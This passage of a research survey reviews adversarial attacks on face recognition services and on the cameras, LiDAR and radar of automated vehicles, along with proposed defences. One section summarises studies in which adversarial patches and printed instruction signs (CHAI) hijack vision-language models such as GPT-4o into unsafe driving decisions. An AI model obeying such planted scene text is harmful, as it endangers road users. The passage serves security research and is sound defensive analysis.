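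The zeros in the table are weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who has the target's scores can always ignore them, so the attack with scores should never do worse than the one without. It did worse on all four adversarially trained models, which suggests that the scores were misleading. Kim and colleagues' plausible explanation is that these models produce very different similarity scores from the ordinary model used as the surrogate. An adaptive attacker would use an adversarially trained surrogate, several of which are in the RobFR library, but Kim and colleagues did not try this.

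An older attack, also tested on the five models, estimates gradients from scores and changes an existing photo over 20,000 steps. It succeeded in less than 4% of cases on the adversarially trained models and in 25.5% on the certified one, though with changes far larger than such defences normally cover. The certified model's guarantee does not apply to the 100-score attack either, because that attack generates a new face instead of slightly altering an existing photo.

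A different way to harden a model is to train it to separate people so well that it can use a stricter threshold. The usual ArcFace loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{k\cos(\phi_y+m)}}{e^{k\cos(\phi_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{k\cos\phi_j}}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the angle between the photo's template and the direction the model has learned for person $j$, $y$ is the person actually shown, and $k$ is a scaling factor. The margin $m$ makes the correct person seem further away than they are, so the model has to bring the template closer to compensate. Kim and colleagues also made every other person seem closer, by replacing $\phi_j$ with $\phi_j-m$. In addition, they split the template at random into two halves for each batch of training photos and required both halves to identify the person. The threshold rose from about 0.2 to about 0.3, and the share of generated faces that matched their targets fell from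 at least 96.7% on two ordinary models to between 2.5% and 15.5%.

Kim and colleagues tested this training method again in their 2026 attack on high-security thresholds. At an FMR of one in a million, the attack succeeded in only 0.13% of cases. Another training method, which spreads templates more evenly, reduced success to 41.3%, compared with 85% and 89% on two ordinary models with the same network design. These are the most promising results for hardened models, but the attacker used the same ordinary surrogate in every test. The defence works partly by making the target's scores differ from the surrogate's, and an attacker who trained a surrogate in the same way might remove much of that difference.

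### Limits on queries and scores

A service can also restrict what an attacker learns by monitoring queries. Older score-based attacks need thousands of them, each a slightly altered version of an earlier one, so an operator can look for runs of near-copies and block the account. Kim and colleagues cite two such detectors, *Blacklight* (2022) and *Mind the Gap* (2025).

Their own attack leaves fewer traces because it is non-adaptive, meaning that no query depends on an earlier answer. The faces have nearly unrelated templates, so the queries look like 100 different people rather than gradual changes to one picture. An operator could still notice 100 different faces being compared with the same stored photo, or recognise a set of faces that an attacker reuses. The first sign is more useful, because an attacker can avoid the second by generating a new set. At Amazon's prices, the attack costs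 only about $0.10 per victim, after a one-time preparation that costs about the same.

A cap on queries therefore has to be low, and it should apply to each stored face, not to each account, because an attacker can open several accounts. Kim and colleagues estimate the minimum number of queries as

$$q\ge d\tau^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the template and $\tau$ the threshold. For templates of 512 numbers, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the minimum from about 20 queries to about 46. The formula assumes that the faces point in random directions, and well-chosen faces need fewer. A cap of five or ten comparisons would leave the attacker with very little information, although a genuine user who fails repeatedly would then need another way in.

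Withholding the scores is simpler. If the service returns only "accept" or "reject", the attacker can no longer form the equations that locate the template, and the service rejects no more genuine users than before. This defence doesn't stop insiders who can see the raw scores, or slower attacks that need only accept-or-reject answers. Kim and colleagues warn that it may conflict with a right to explanation under the EU AI Act and data protection law. That is their interpretation, and a service could presumably explain a decision without giving a precise score for every comparison.

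They also suggest adding random noise to the scores. Genuine users are unaffected if the service adds noise only to the reported score and bases its decision on the exact one. But if the noise changes with every request, an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Averaging 100 repeats reduces the error to a tenth. To prevent this, the service would have to return the same noisy score each time or limit repeated queries.

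### What the standard tests cover

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. Laboratories show fakes and real people to the camera and report how often the system gets each wrong. The ISO/IEC draft on injection describes the 30107 series as covering anything presented to the sensor to interfere with the system. A printed adversarial patch fits that description, but a laboratory can find a weakness to such patches only if it includes one in the test.

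A product can pass a certification test and still accept some fakes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, introduced two levels that allow a product to accept up to 15% or 7% of presentation attacks (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2023). The tests have included deepfake videos since 2023, according to the version history in the group's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

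NIST tested commercial liveness software in 2023. Its separate evaluation of face recognition reports accuracy at false match rates as low as one in a million, but those rates measure chance matches and exclude faces constructed to match.

Tests for injection attacks are newer. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the European specification CEN/TS 18099, was the only one in operation in July 2026, according to Biometric Update. An ISO/IEC standard that builds on it is expected in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a testing laboratory.

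The ISO/IEC draft rates each successful attack by the time, skill, equipment and access it requires, rather than setting a tolerable share of successful attacks. A product fails if any attack rated at or below the level of the test succeeds repeatedly. An attack rated above that level counts as a residual risk, and the product can still pass. For example, an expert might need ten working days to develop an attack with ordinary equipment, public information and a photo from the internet, and a few hours to repeat it. If nobody supervises the check and access to the product is easy, this attack scores 18 points, which counts as "basic", and a product fails if it succeeds repeatedly. For the second of the draft's three levels, testers spend 25 person-days and try at least ten types of fake and two methods of injection.

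The draft recommends that products reject no more than 15% of genuine users, measured over at least 300 attempts. This limit is loose enough that the virtual camera detector described above would meet it while missing 10% of attacks, although the detector could still fail the security test if it repeatedly missed even one easy attack. Some vendors report far lower rates. For example, iProov (2026) reports 1.3% false rejections in a test against the European specification.

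The draft's examples of injected material include replayed videos, edited and morphed images, deepfakes and synthetic faces, but not patterns optimised against a recognition model. Its definition of a modified sample is broad enough to include such patterns, and testers must try some fakes that the developer has not listed. But the draft does not require laboratories to attack the recognition model using gradients, a surrogate model or similarity scores.

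## How are the cameras of automated vehicles fooled?

An automated vehicle uses several models to process its camera images. One finds cars, pedestrians and signs, and another finds the lane. Some designs also map the road or use a language model to choose the next action. These models produce different kinds of output, so an attacker has to optimise a different quantity against each.

### How a patch hides an object

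An object detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and a confidence score. YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of detectors, does this in one pass. It reduces an image of 416 by 416 pixels to a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and each cell proposes five boxes, which makes 845 in all. Each proposal is a list of numbers:

$$[\,x,\;y,\;w,\;h,\;p_{\text{obj}},\;p_1,\dots,p_n\,]$$

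Here $x$ and $y$ give the position of the box, $w$ and $h$ its width and height, and $p_{\text{obj}}$ the probability that it contains any object. The remaining numbers are the probabilities of the classes, such as person or car. The software multiplies $p_{\text{obj}}$ by the highest class probability to get the confidence score, and discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

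To hide an object, an attacker must push every box that covers it below the threshold, because otherwise the next best box takes the place of the best. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed square about 40 cm wide that hides the person holding it. They looked for the pattern $P$ that minimises

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

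where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest value of $p_{\text{obj}}$ in the image. The other two terms help the pattern survive printing and filming:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|\qquad L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{a_p^2+b_p^2}$$

The non-printability score $L_{\text{nps}}$ measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours a printer can produce. The total variation $L_{\text{tv}}$ combines each pixel's differences from the pixel below it, $a_p$, and the pixel to its right, $b_p$. A low total variation means broad, smooth areas, which a camera can still resolve from a distance. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from trial and error.

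The software optimises the pattern on photographs of people, randomly varying the angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise, as with the printed turtle. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that most white-box physical attacks combine such random changes with a printability score.

On test photographs, the patch cut the share of people detected to 26.5%, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. Lowering the class probability instead of $p_{\text{obj}}$ was much less effective, with 77.6% still detected. One patch optimised partly on the class probability resembled a teddy bear, and the detector detected a teddy bear. Printed patches also hid people on video, although Thys and colleagues give no success rate. The patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

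### Stickers on signs and pictures on the road

Stop signs are an easier target than people because they all have the same shape and colours, so an attacker knows exactly where the pattern will be. However, a sticker on a sign fills few pixels until the vehicle is close. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this with a small test car, a printed stop sign and patches designed to look like natural images.

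At 30 cm, the largest optimised patches lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 90 cm, they lowered it by only about 0.01. Plain white and black squares of the same size lowered it by 0.27 and 0.23 at 30 cm, so most of the effect probably came from covering part of the sign. At 60 cm, the black square lowered confidence more than any optimised patch did. The large patches filled about 14% of the camera image at the closest distance, far more than a sticker on a real sign would fill while a car still had room to brake.

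Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, studied an appearing attack that uses the trick behind three-dimensional street art. A distorted picture of a car lies flat on the road and looks like an upright car from one particular position. If the camera is at height $H$ and the picture starts at distance $d$, an illusion of height $h$ and width $w$ needs a picture with

$$\text{length}=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{far edge}=\frac{w\,H}{H-h}$$

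In the CARLA driving simulator, the picture fooled four detectors in every frame at some point between 6 and 9 metres away, although it had been optimised using only YOLOv2. Rain reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Shuvo and Hossain's formulas suggest that the picture would be conspicuous, although they describe it as inconspicuous. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, an illusion one metre high at a distance of eight metres needs a picture 16 metres long. The picture's far edge must be three times as wide as its near edge, so a picture of a car 1.8 metres wide would spread to 5.4 metres, which is wider than a normal lane. The top of the illusion also cannot be higher than the camera.

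### Patches that transfer to other detectors

An attacker rarely knows which detector a vehicle uses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, adjusts the weight of each detector during the search so that neither dominates. It also blanks out random parts of the patch to keep the attack from depending on one small area.

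The table gives mean average precision on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms, so a lower score means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier method, here optimised on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
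| AdvPatch | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

Only the SSD results show how AdvAD performs on an unseen detector. AdvAD beat AdvPatch there by 5.4 points, and by 2.5 points on a second dataset. Removing the adaptive weights changed the scores by at most 0.4 points, so the improvement may come mainly from using two surrogates instead of one. Zhu and colleagues also show printed patches working in street and indoor scenes but report no success rates for these.

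In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested transfer much more widely. They rebuilt real street scenes in three dimensions from camera and LiDAR recordings, then added walking figures whose clothes carried the pattern. The search aimed to lower the detector's confidence and also penalised differences between consecutive frames, so that the detector would not briefly find the pedestrian again. Optimising with moving figures instead of a single pose raised the success rate on YOLOv5 from 59.8% to 85.0%.

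The same pattern fooled ten other conventional detectors, including YOLO26, released in 2026, in 63.9% to 82.5% of cases. It was less successful against RT-DETR (36.5%) and four detectors that find objects from a written description (19.1% to 39.8%). These figures come from simulation. For both Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, the paper reports the same results for direct and transfer attacks, so one of the two sets may be mislabelled. In videos of a real pedestrian, YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night, but YOLOv5 was also the surrogate model used to create the pattern.

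### Patterns that shift the lane

A lane detector outputs curves instead of boxes, so an attacker has to bend the curve over many frames, not just lower a confidence score. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied a system whose steering can turn by at most 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 miles per hour, one fooled frame therefore moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, while the car has to move 735 millimetres to leave a motorway lane.

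The frames also depend on one another. If the attack steers the car right, the next frame shows more of the right side of the road, and the pattern appears at a new angle. Sato and colleagues handled this by calculating how the car would move after each frame and shifting the recorded picture to match. Their objective adds up how far the detected lane bends over the whole sequence. They could not optimise the steering angle directly, because the steps that calculate it from the lane do not provide usable gradients.

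Sato and colleagues designed a sheet that resembles an ordinary road repair but carries a pattern of grey stains. It leaves the lane markings intact, and the stains must be darker than the markings. They tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of attempts succeeded, in 0.9 seconds or less on average. The attacker had full knowledge of the system and had filmed the road in advance.

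Lane detectors can also make such errors without being attacked. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) examines cracks, road repairs, tyre marks, guard rails and shadows that resemble lane markings.

Newer systems use several cameras to draw a map of road edges, lane dividers and crossings while the vehicle drives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that two such models, MapTR and VectorMapNet, tend to draw the left and right edges of a road as mirror images. Even without an attack, MapTR drew 31 of 100 forks, merges and similar scenes as symmetrical, and VectorMapNet drew 60. An attacker can exploit this tendency by disturbing the camera's view of the edge that turns off, so that the model draws a straight road.

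Lou and colleagues used a patch or a flashlight at the roadside to make turnings vanish from the vehicle's map. Average mapping precision fell by no more than 9.9%, yet up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable, because an error at a single turning can block a route while barely changing the average over the whole map. The attack also produced false straight edges in a test vehicle's map at five real locations.

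### Interference with the camera

The flashlight attack uses glare in the camera lens instead of a printed pattern. The attacker only has to find a position from which the glare covers the right part of the scene. Lou and colleagues searched for this position using the model's outputs, without its gradients. They also describe earlier attacks that project false lane markings onto the road at night or block sunlight to cast a misleading shadow. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, though not intended as an attack, can disturb object detection in driver assistance systems.

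Besides dazzling a camera, rapidly changing light can put coloured stripes across its image. Most digital cameras record an image row by row, so a laser or lamp that flickers faster than the frame rate lights some rows and not others. The stripes can change, for example, how a model classifies a traffic light.

Cameras with image stabilisation use a motion sensor to measure shake. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency causes false readings, so the stabiliser corrects for movement that is not happening and blurs an otherwise sharp image. In 2021, Xiaoyu Ji and colleagues showed that such blur can make detectors miss objects, detect objects that are not there or mislabel them. Electromagnetic signals can also corrupt strips of the image by disturbing the electrical signal between the image sensor and the processor.

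These attacks leave no evidence on the road, but the attacker has much less control over the image than with a printed pattern and needs equipment that is switched on and aimed while the vehicle passes.

### Camouflage against several cameras

A vehicle with cameras on all sides can merge their pictures into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the surrounding ground seen from above. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the cameras recorded there. Several models use the same grid, for example to detect objects or to mark which areas other vehicles occupy.

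A patch on the back of a car does little against a system with several cameras. The patch disappears from view when the automated vehicle drives alongside, and two neighbouring cameras may record the same car from different positions. Some models, including the widely used BEVFormer, also use information from earlier frames. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that covers the whole car and works from every side.

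Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed such an attack and named it BEVCA. They simulated each scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without any car, and tried to make the two grids match. If $M$ is the part of the grid around the car, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|B_i^{\text{car}}-B_i^{\text{empty}}\right|$$

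where $B_i$ are the grid's features. When $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low, the grid looks as if the road were empty, so every model that relies on the grid is likely to miss the car. Restricting the sum to $M$ is essential because the car affects only about 3% of the grid. Without this restriction, the attack had almost no effect.

In simulation, the camouflage cut BEVFormer's average precision for the car from 0.618 to 0.191, while the best earlier texture cut it only to 0.559. Lyu and colleagues did not re-optimise the earlier textures for this car and these models, which put those textures at a disadvantage. The attack also reduced precision on four other versions of BEVFormer, from 0.514–0.750 to 0.285–0.381.

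Lyu and colleagues then printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from many distances and angles with six cameras. They counted the attack as successful when a model that had detected the car in normal paint did not detect it with the pattern on.

| Model | Role in the attack | BEVCA | Best earlier texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | Surrogate | 49.6% | 30.0% |
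| BEVFormer-small | Unfamiliar, similar design | 47.0% | 29.5% |
| BEVDet-R50 | Unfamiliar, different design | 64.4% | 42.8% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | Unfamiliar, different design | 42.1% | 35.0% |

The average on the three unfamiliar models was 51.18%. The BEVDet results are the better evidence of transfer, because BEVDet builds its grid differently. They come from 150 sets of photographs of one car, and the attacker would have to optimise a new pattern for a car of a different shape. The test measured missed detections, not whether a moving vehicle would have hit the car.

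### Patches and signs against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Researchers have proposed such models for driving because they may handle unusual situations better. An attacker can try to change what the model recognises in the image, or place text in the scene that the model follows as an instruction.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, tried to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that was not there. Their method chooses the place, shape and content of the patch:

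1. GPT-4o suggests a surface in the scene where someone could plausibly attach a patch.
2. The search starts with a large area around the centre of that surface and shrinks it to about 1% of the image. Gradients decide which parts to keep.
3. Meanwhile, the search adjusts the pixels so that several versions of the image model CLIP compute similar features for the scene and for a picture of a stop sign.

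Guo and colleagues tested adversarial patches on 992 street photographs and asked each model which object was most likely to affect the next driving decision. GPT-4o reported the false stop sign in 40.3% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%. In a separate set of ten real scenes, digital patches worked on GPT-4o in five scenes and on Claude Sonnet 4 in two. When the researchers printed the patches and photographed them, the attack worked on GPT-4o in two scenes and on Claude Sonnet 4 in one.

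*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) uses signs that anyone can read, such as "Proceed onward". A language model proposes short commands and uses the target model's answers to find which ones work. A second search then picks the command, letter colour and background colour that work best across many images. The attacker must know the target model's standing instructions and be able to query it.

The signs were tested in two driving settings and in two tests with simulated drones. One driving setting used street photographs and the questions of DriveLM, a research system that reasons about a scene before choosing an action. In the other, a small robot car had to stop for an obstacle despite a printed sign with the instruction to keep going. The last column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

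| Setting | Model | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM questions, new photographs | GPT-4o | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| DriveLM questions, new photographs | InternVL2.5 8B | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 54.3% | 17.4% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 8B | 42.1% | 17.4% |

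The rate for GPT-4o was almost the same, 81.8%, on the photographs used to design the signs. InternVL often chose the wrong action without any sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points on new photographs.

The success rates of PhysPatch and CHAI are not directly comparable. For PhysPatch, Guo and colleagues allowed only faint changes to a small area and optimised them on surrogate models, while for CHAI, Burbano and colleagues used conspicuous signs and tuned them on the target model itself. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and neither tested a full-size vehicle.

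The two attacks also exploit different errors. A texture attack makes the model misrecognise what is in front of it. The pattern means nothing to a person, and it works only if the target computes similar features to the surrogate and the fine detail survives printing. In CHAI, the model reads the sign correctly but gives it too much weight. In one robot test, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision in its explanation, but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

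Because a sign's message is in its words, it can still work after changes that would make an adversarial texture fail. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. Colour still mattered in the DriveLM setting, where signs telling the car to proceed succeeded in 84.2% of cases with optimised colours but only 66.2% with plain colours such as black and white.

Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new photographs to its better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads better may be easier to hijack unless it also gets better at judging which signs to obey. A vehicle cannot ignore all text, because it has to obey a road worker who holds up a handwritten sign.

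## Can LiDAR, radar and combined sensors be fooled too?

Unlike cameras, which only receive light, LiDAR and radar send out a signal and measure its echo. An attacker who transmits a false echo can change the measurement before any model processes it.

### How false pulses add and remove objects

A LiDAR emits a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

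$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (ns), for example, means an object 30 metres away. Each measurement gives one point, and sweeping the beam across the scene gives a point cloud, in which a detector looks for cars and people.

A basic LiDAR receiver cannot distinguish its own laser's pulses from an attacker's. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 ns after the LiDAR fires and is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records a point at 15 metres. An appearing attack has to do this for many neighbouring points, so the attacker must know the LiDAR's scan pattern and pick up some of its light to synchronise with it. If the attacker records each pulse and sends it back, the delay puts the false point further away than the attacker. To place it closer, the attacker has to predict the next pulse and fire before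 it arrives.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an early attack of this kind on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could reliably place at most 200 points, while later laser attacks on the same model of LiDAR placed up to 3,000.

A hiding attack can use the same method to move an object's points far away. A simpler version, which requires no knowledge of the scan pattern, floods the receiver with rapid pulses. The false returns mask the real echoes and scatter the object's points at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that software cannot recover the scene from such a point cloud because the points are almost pure noise. The paper proposes rebuilding the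 scene from the full waveform, the receiver's complete record of the light that reached it.

### A test at 60 km/h

Until recently, researchers had shown these attacks only on vehicles that stood still or moved very slowly. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that can aim at a LiDAR on a fast-moving car. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by its laser light, a neural network tracks it from frame to frame, and a motor turns two lasers towards it. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree would make the lasers miss by about 1.7 metres, so the researchers also widened the beams to 60 cm. The device cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory equipment worth several times as much.

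The test took place on a private road. A pedestrian stood two metres beside the lane, ten metres from the device, while a human driver approached at up to 60 km/h. The device could aim at the car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian in 96% of cases when the car was 20 to 30 metres away from the pedestrian, and in every case between 30 and 70 metres. At that speed, the car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time.

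The attacker did not need to know the detection model or the scan pattern. But the road had to be straight and flat, and the LiDAR had to be at a known height, because the device could turn only from side to side.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, another open-source driving system, and detected obstacles with an older LiDAR. It stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without an attack, but drove into the car at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, it braked from 15 km/h to a stop in front of a wall that did not exist. A crash at 60 km/h is therefore inferred from two separate experiments, but it is plausible for a vehicle that relies on LiDAR alone.

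### Pulse fingerprints and an attack that beats them

Many newer LiDARs vary the time between measurements to avoid interfering with one another. Attackers therefore cannot predict the next pulse, which makes it nearly impossible to place false objects at chosen positions. They can still flood the sensor, because flooding requires no prediction.

Pulse fingerprinting is a stronger defence. The LiDAR appears to send two pulses for each measurement, separated by a random gap, and to accept only a pair of echoes with the same gap. Sato and colleagues measured gaps of 250 to 450 ns in one product. The receiver has to allow a small timing error, $T_\alpha$. If the attacker's pulses are $T_A$ apart, the chance that one of them fits the expected gap is roughly

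$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

If the LiDAR tolerates an error of 50 ns, an attacker who fires a pulse every 1,000 ns succeeds 5% of the time. Firing every 50 ns always succeeds, so the attacker does not have to guess the gap.

Firing that fast overheats the laser and dims its pulses until they no longer outshine the real echo. Sato and colleagues solved this with an adaptive attack that fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. If the object fits within 20 degrees horizontally and vertically, the laser can stay off 97% of the time. The attacker has to know roughly when the LiDAR scans each direction, and can work this out from the light the LiDAR emits.

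Indoors, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted LiDARs. The adaptive attack removed 100% from one and 96% from the other, but it was less effective on the moving car. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The rates without an attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Flooding, no known fingerprint | No attack, same LiDAR | Adaptive attack, fingerprinted LiDAR | No attack, same LiDAR |
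|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

At 20 to 30 metres, the adaptive attack made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time anyway. Sato and colleagues explain that their device often failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. Beyond 50 metres, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the detector always found when there was no attack. The paper's headline figure of 96% at driving speed comes from ordinary flooding, not from the attack on the fingerprinted LiDAR.

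Manufacturers cannot simply add more pulses to the fingerprint, since this would require more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or reduce the LiDAR's range. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, a team that includes several researchers from the 2025 study, instead vary the strength of the two pulses as well as the gap. The receiver accepts a pair only if

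$$|\Delta\hat t-\Delta t|\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|\hat r-r|\le\epsilon$$

where $\Delta t$ is the gap, $r$ the ratio of the two pulses' strengths, hats mark the measured values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey.

In the experiment, 73% of measurements succeeded under attack with the defence, and none did without it. However, the researchers made two separate indoor scans at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. The chip has not yet done this live. They also tested only ordinary flooding, not the adaptive attack that prompted the second check. An attacker who varied the strength of rapid pulses might still match some pairs by chance.

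### Electromagnetic interference

The wiring inside a LiDAR can act as an antenna. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, directed radio-frequency signals at five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects:

- **Shifted points.** Interference in the receiver changed measured distances by up to about 10 cm.
- **Missing points.** A strong signal swamped the receiver. At other frequencies, it disturbed the LiDAR's temperature and voltage sensors, so that its fault detection discarded good measurements.
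- **Shutdown.** False readings of the motor's speed made two of the LiDARs switch off until someone restarted them. This worked only from within about 50 cm.
- **False points.** Timed signals added more than 16,000 points to one LiDAR's output, over five times as many as earlier laser attacks.

The attack removed points from all five LiDARs, though three that encode their laser pulses lost only some of their points. Checking the light helps little when the interference enters through the wiring or makes the LiDAR reject its own data.

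The attacker has to be close but does not need to aim precisely. Jin and colleagues hid a car while attacking from at most 5.5 metres away. With the target vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, they succeeded in 87.2% of frames when following it and 83.5% from the roadside. They did not test a commercial automated vehicle.

### Shaped objects and mirrors

Unlike lasers and radio signals, which falsify the measurements, an adversarial object leaves them correct, but its shape produces a point cloud that the model misinterprets. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object on a vehicle's roof that hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection with a success rate of 80%. Such an object needs no power or synchronisation, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that its effect depends on its position and the particular model.

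Mirrors also need no power, but they do falsify the measurement. A tilted mirror can deflect the pulse so that the surface behind it returns no echo. If the deflected pulse hits something else and returns by the same route, the LiDAR places that object behind the mirror, in the direction it fired. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add and remove obstacles in Autoware and cause dangerous driving decisions. They tested different arrangements in the CARLA simulator. Pulse fingerprinting would not help, because the echo comes from the LiDAR's own laser.

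### False radar echoes

Most automotive radars send a continuous radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen further, and the difference gives the distance:

$$f_{\text{diff}}=\frac{2Sd}{c}$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. If it rises by 15 MHz per microsecond, an object 30 metres away gives a difference of 3 MHz. An attacker who sends a copy of the signal timed to give 1.5 MHz creates an object at 15 metres. The radar also measures speed, from small changes between successive echoes.

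A false object that jumps closer while its measured speed stays at zero is easy to reject. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov (2021) used a single transmitter to control both measured distance and speed, so that a phantom car appeared to brake hard in a physically consistent way. The attack in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) added several false moving objects and used noise to hide real ones.

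In *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attacker has to know the radar's type and signal details, but not the software that interprets the data. The equipment can be cheap. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes an attack that falsified distances with a replica radar chip and a microcontroller board.

### Does a second sensor protect the vehicle?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before detection, for example by adding LiDAR points to the matching parts of a camera image. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the results. Many recent models use an approach between these two, merging features that separate networks have computed.

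With simple late-fusion rules, a second sensor does not protect against every attack. If the vehicle reports an object only when camera and LiDAR agree, an appearing attack has to fool both, but a hiding attack has to fool only one. If one detection is enough, the reverse is true. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but this helps only if at least two sensors can detect the object and the attacker can fool only one.

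When a model learns to combine sensor data, its training determines how much each sensor counts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar models on recorded data, disturbing one sensor at a time. Strong vertical blur in the camera image cut the average precision of CRN, the better of two object detectors, from 0.473 to 0.354, although the radar data were intact. The errors of a model that estimates distances grew fivefold. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's precision only from 0.575 to 0.559.

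These models resist radar attacks largely because they rely mainly on the camera. This also means that the radar cannot compensate when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues did not compare them with camera-only models, so the radar may still have helped somewhat. They also tested only untargeted disturbances, and an attacker who optimised false radar points against a model might do more damage.

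Jin and colleagues added random distance errors of up to 10 cm to recorded LiDAR data and found that models that combined LiDAR with a camera generally lost less precision than LiDAR-only models. However, this was a simulation of their mildest attack, and every model kept more than 92% of its normal precision.

A second LiDAR adds only limited protection. Sato and colleagues note that LiDARs interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so usually only one covers each part of the scene. An attacker could also aim a separate device at each LiDAR.

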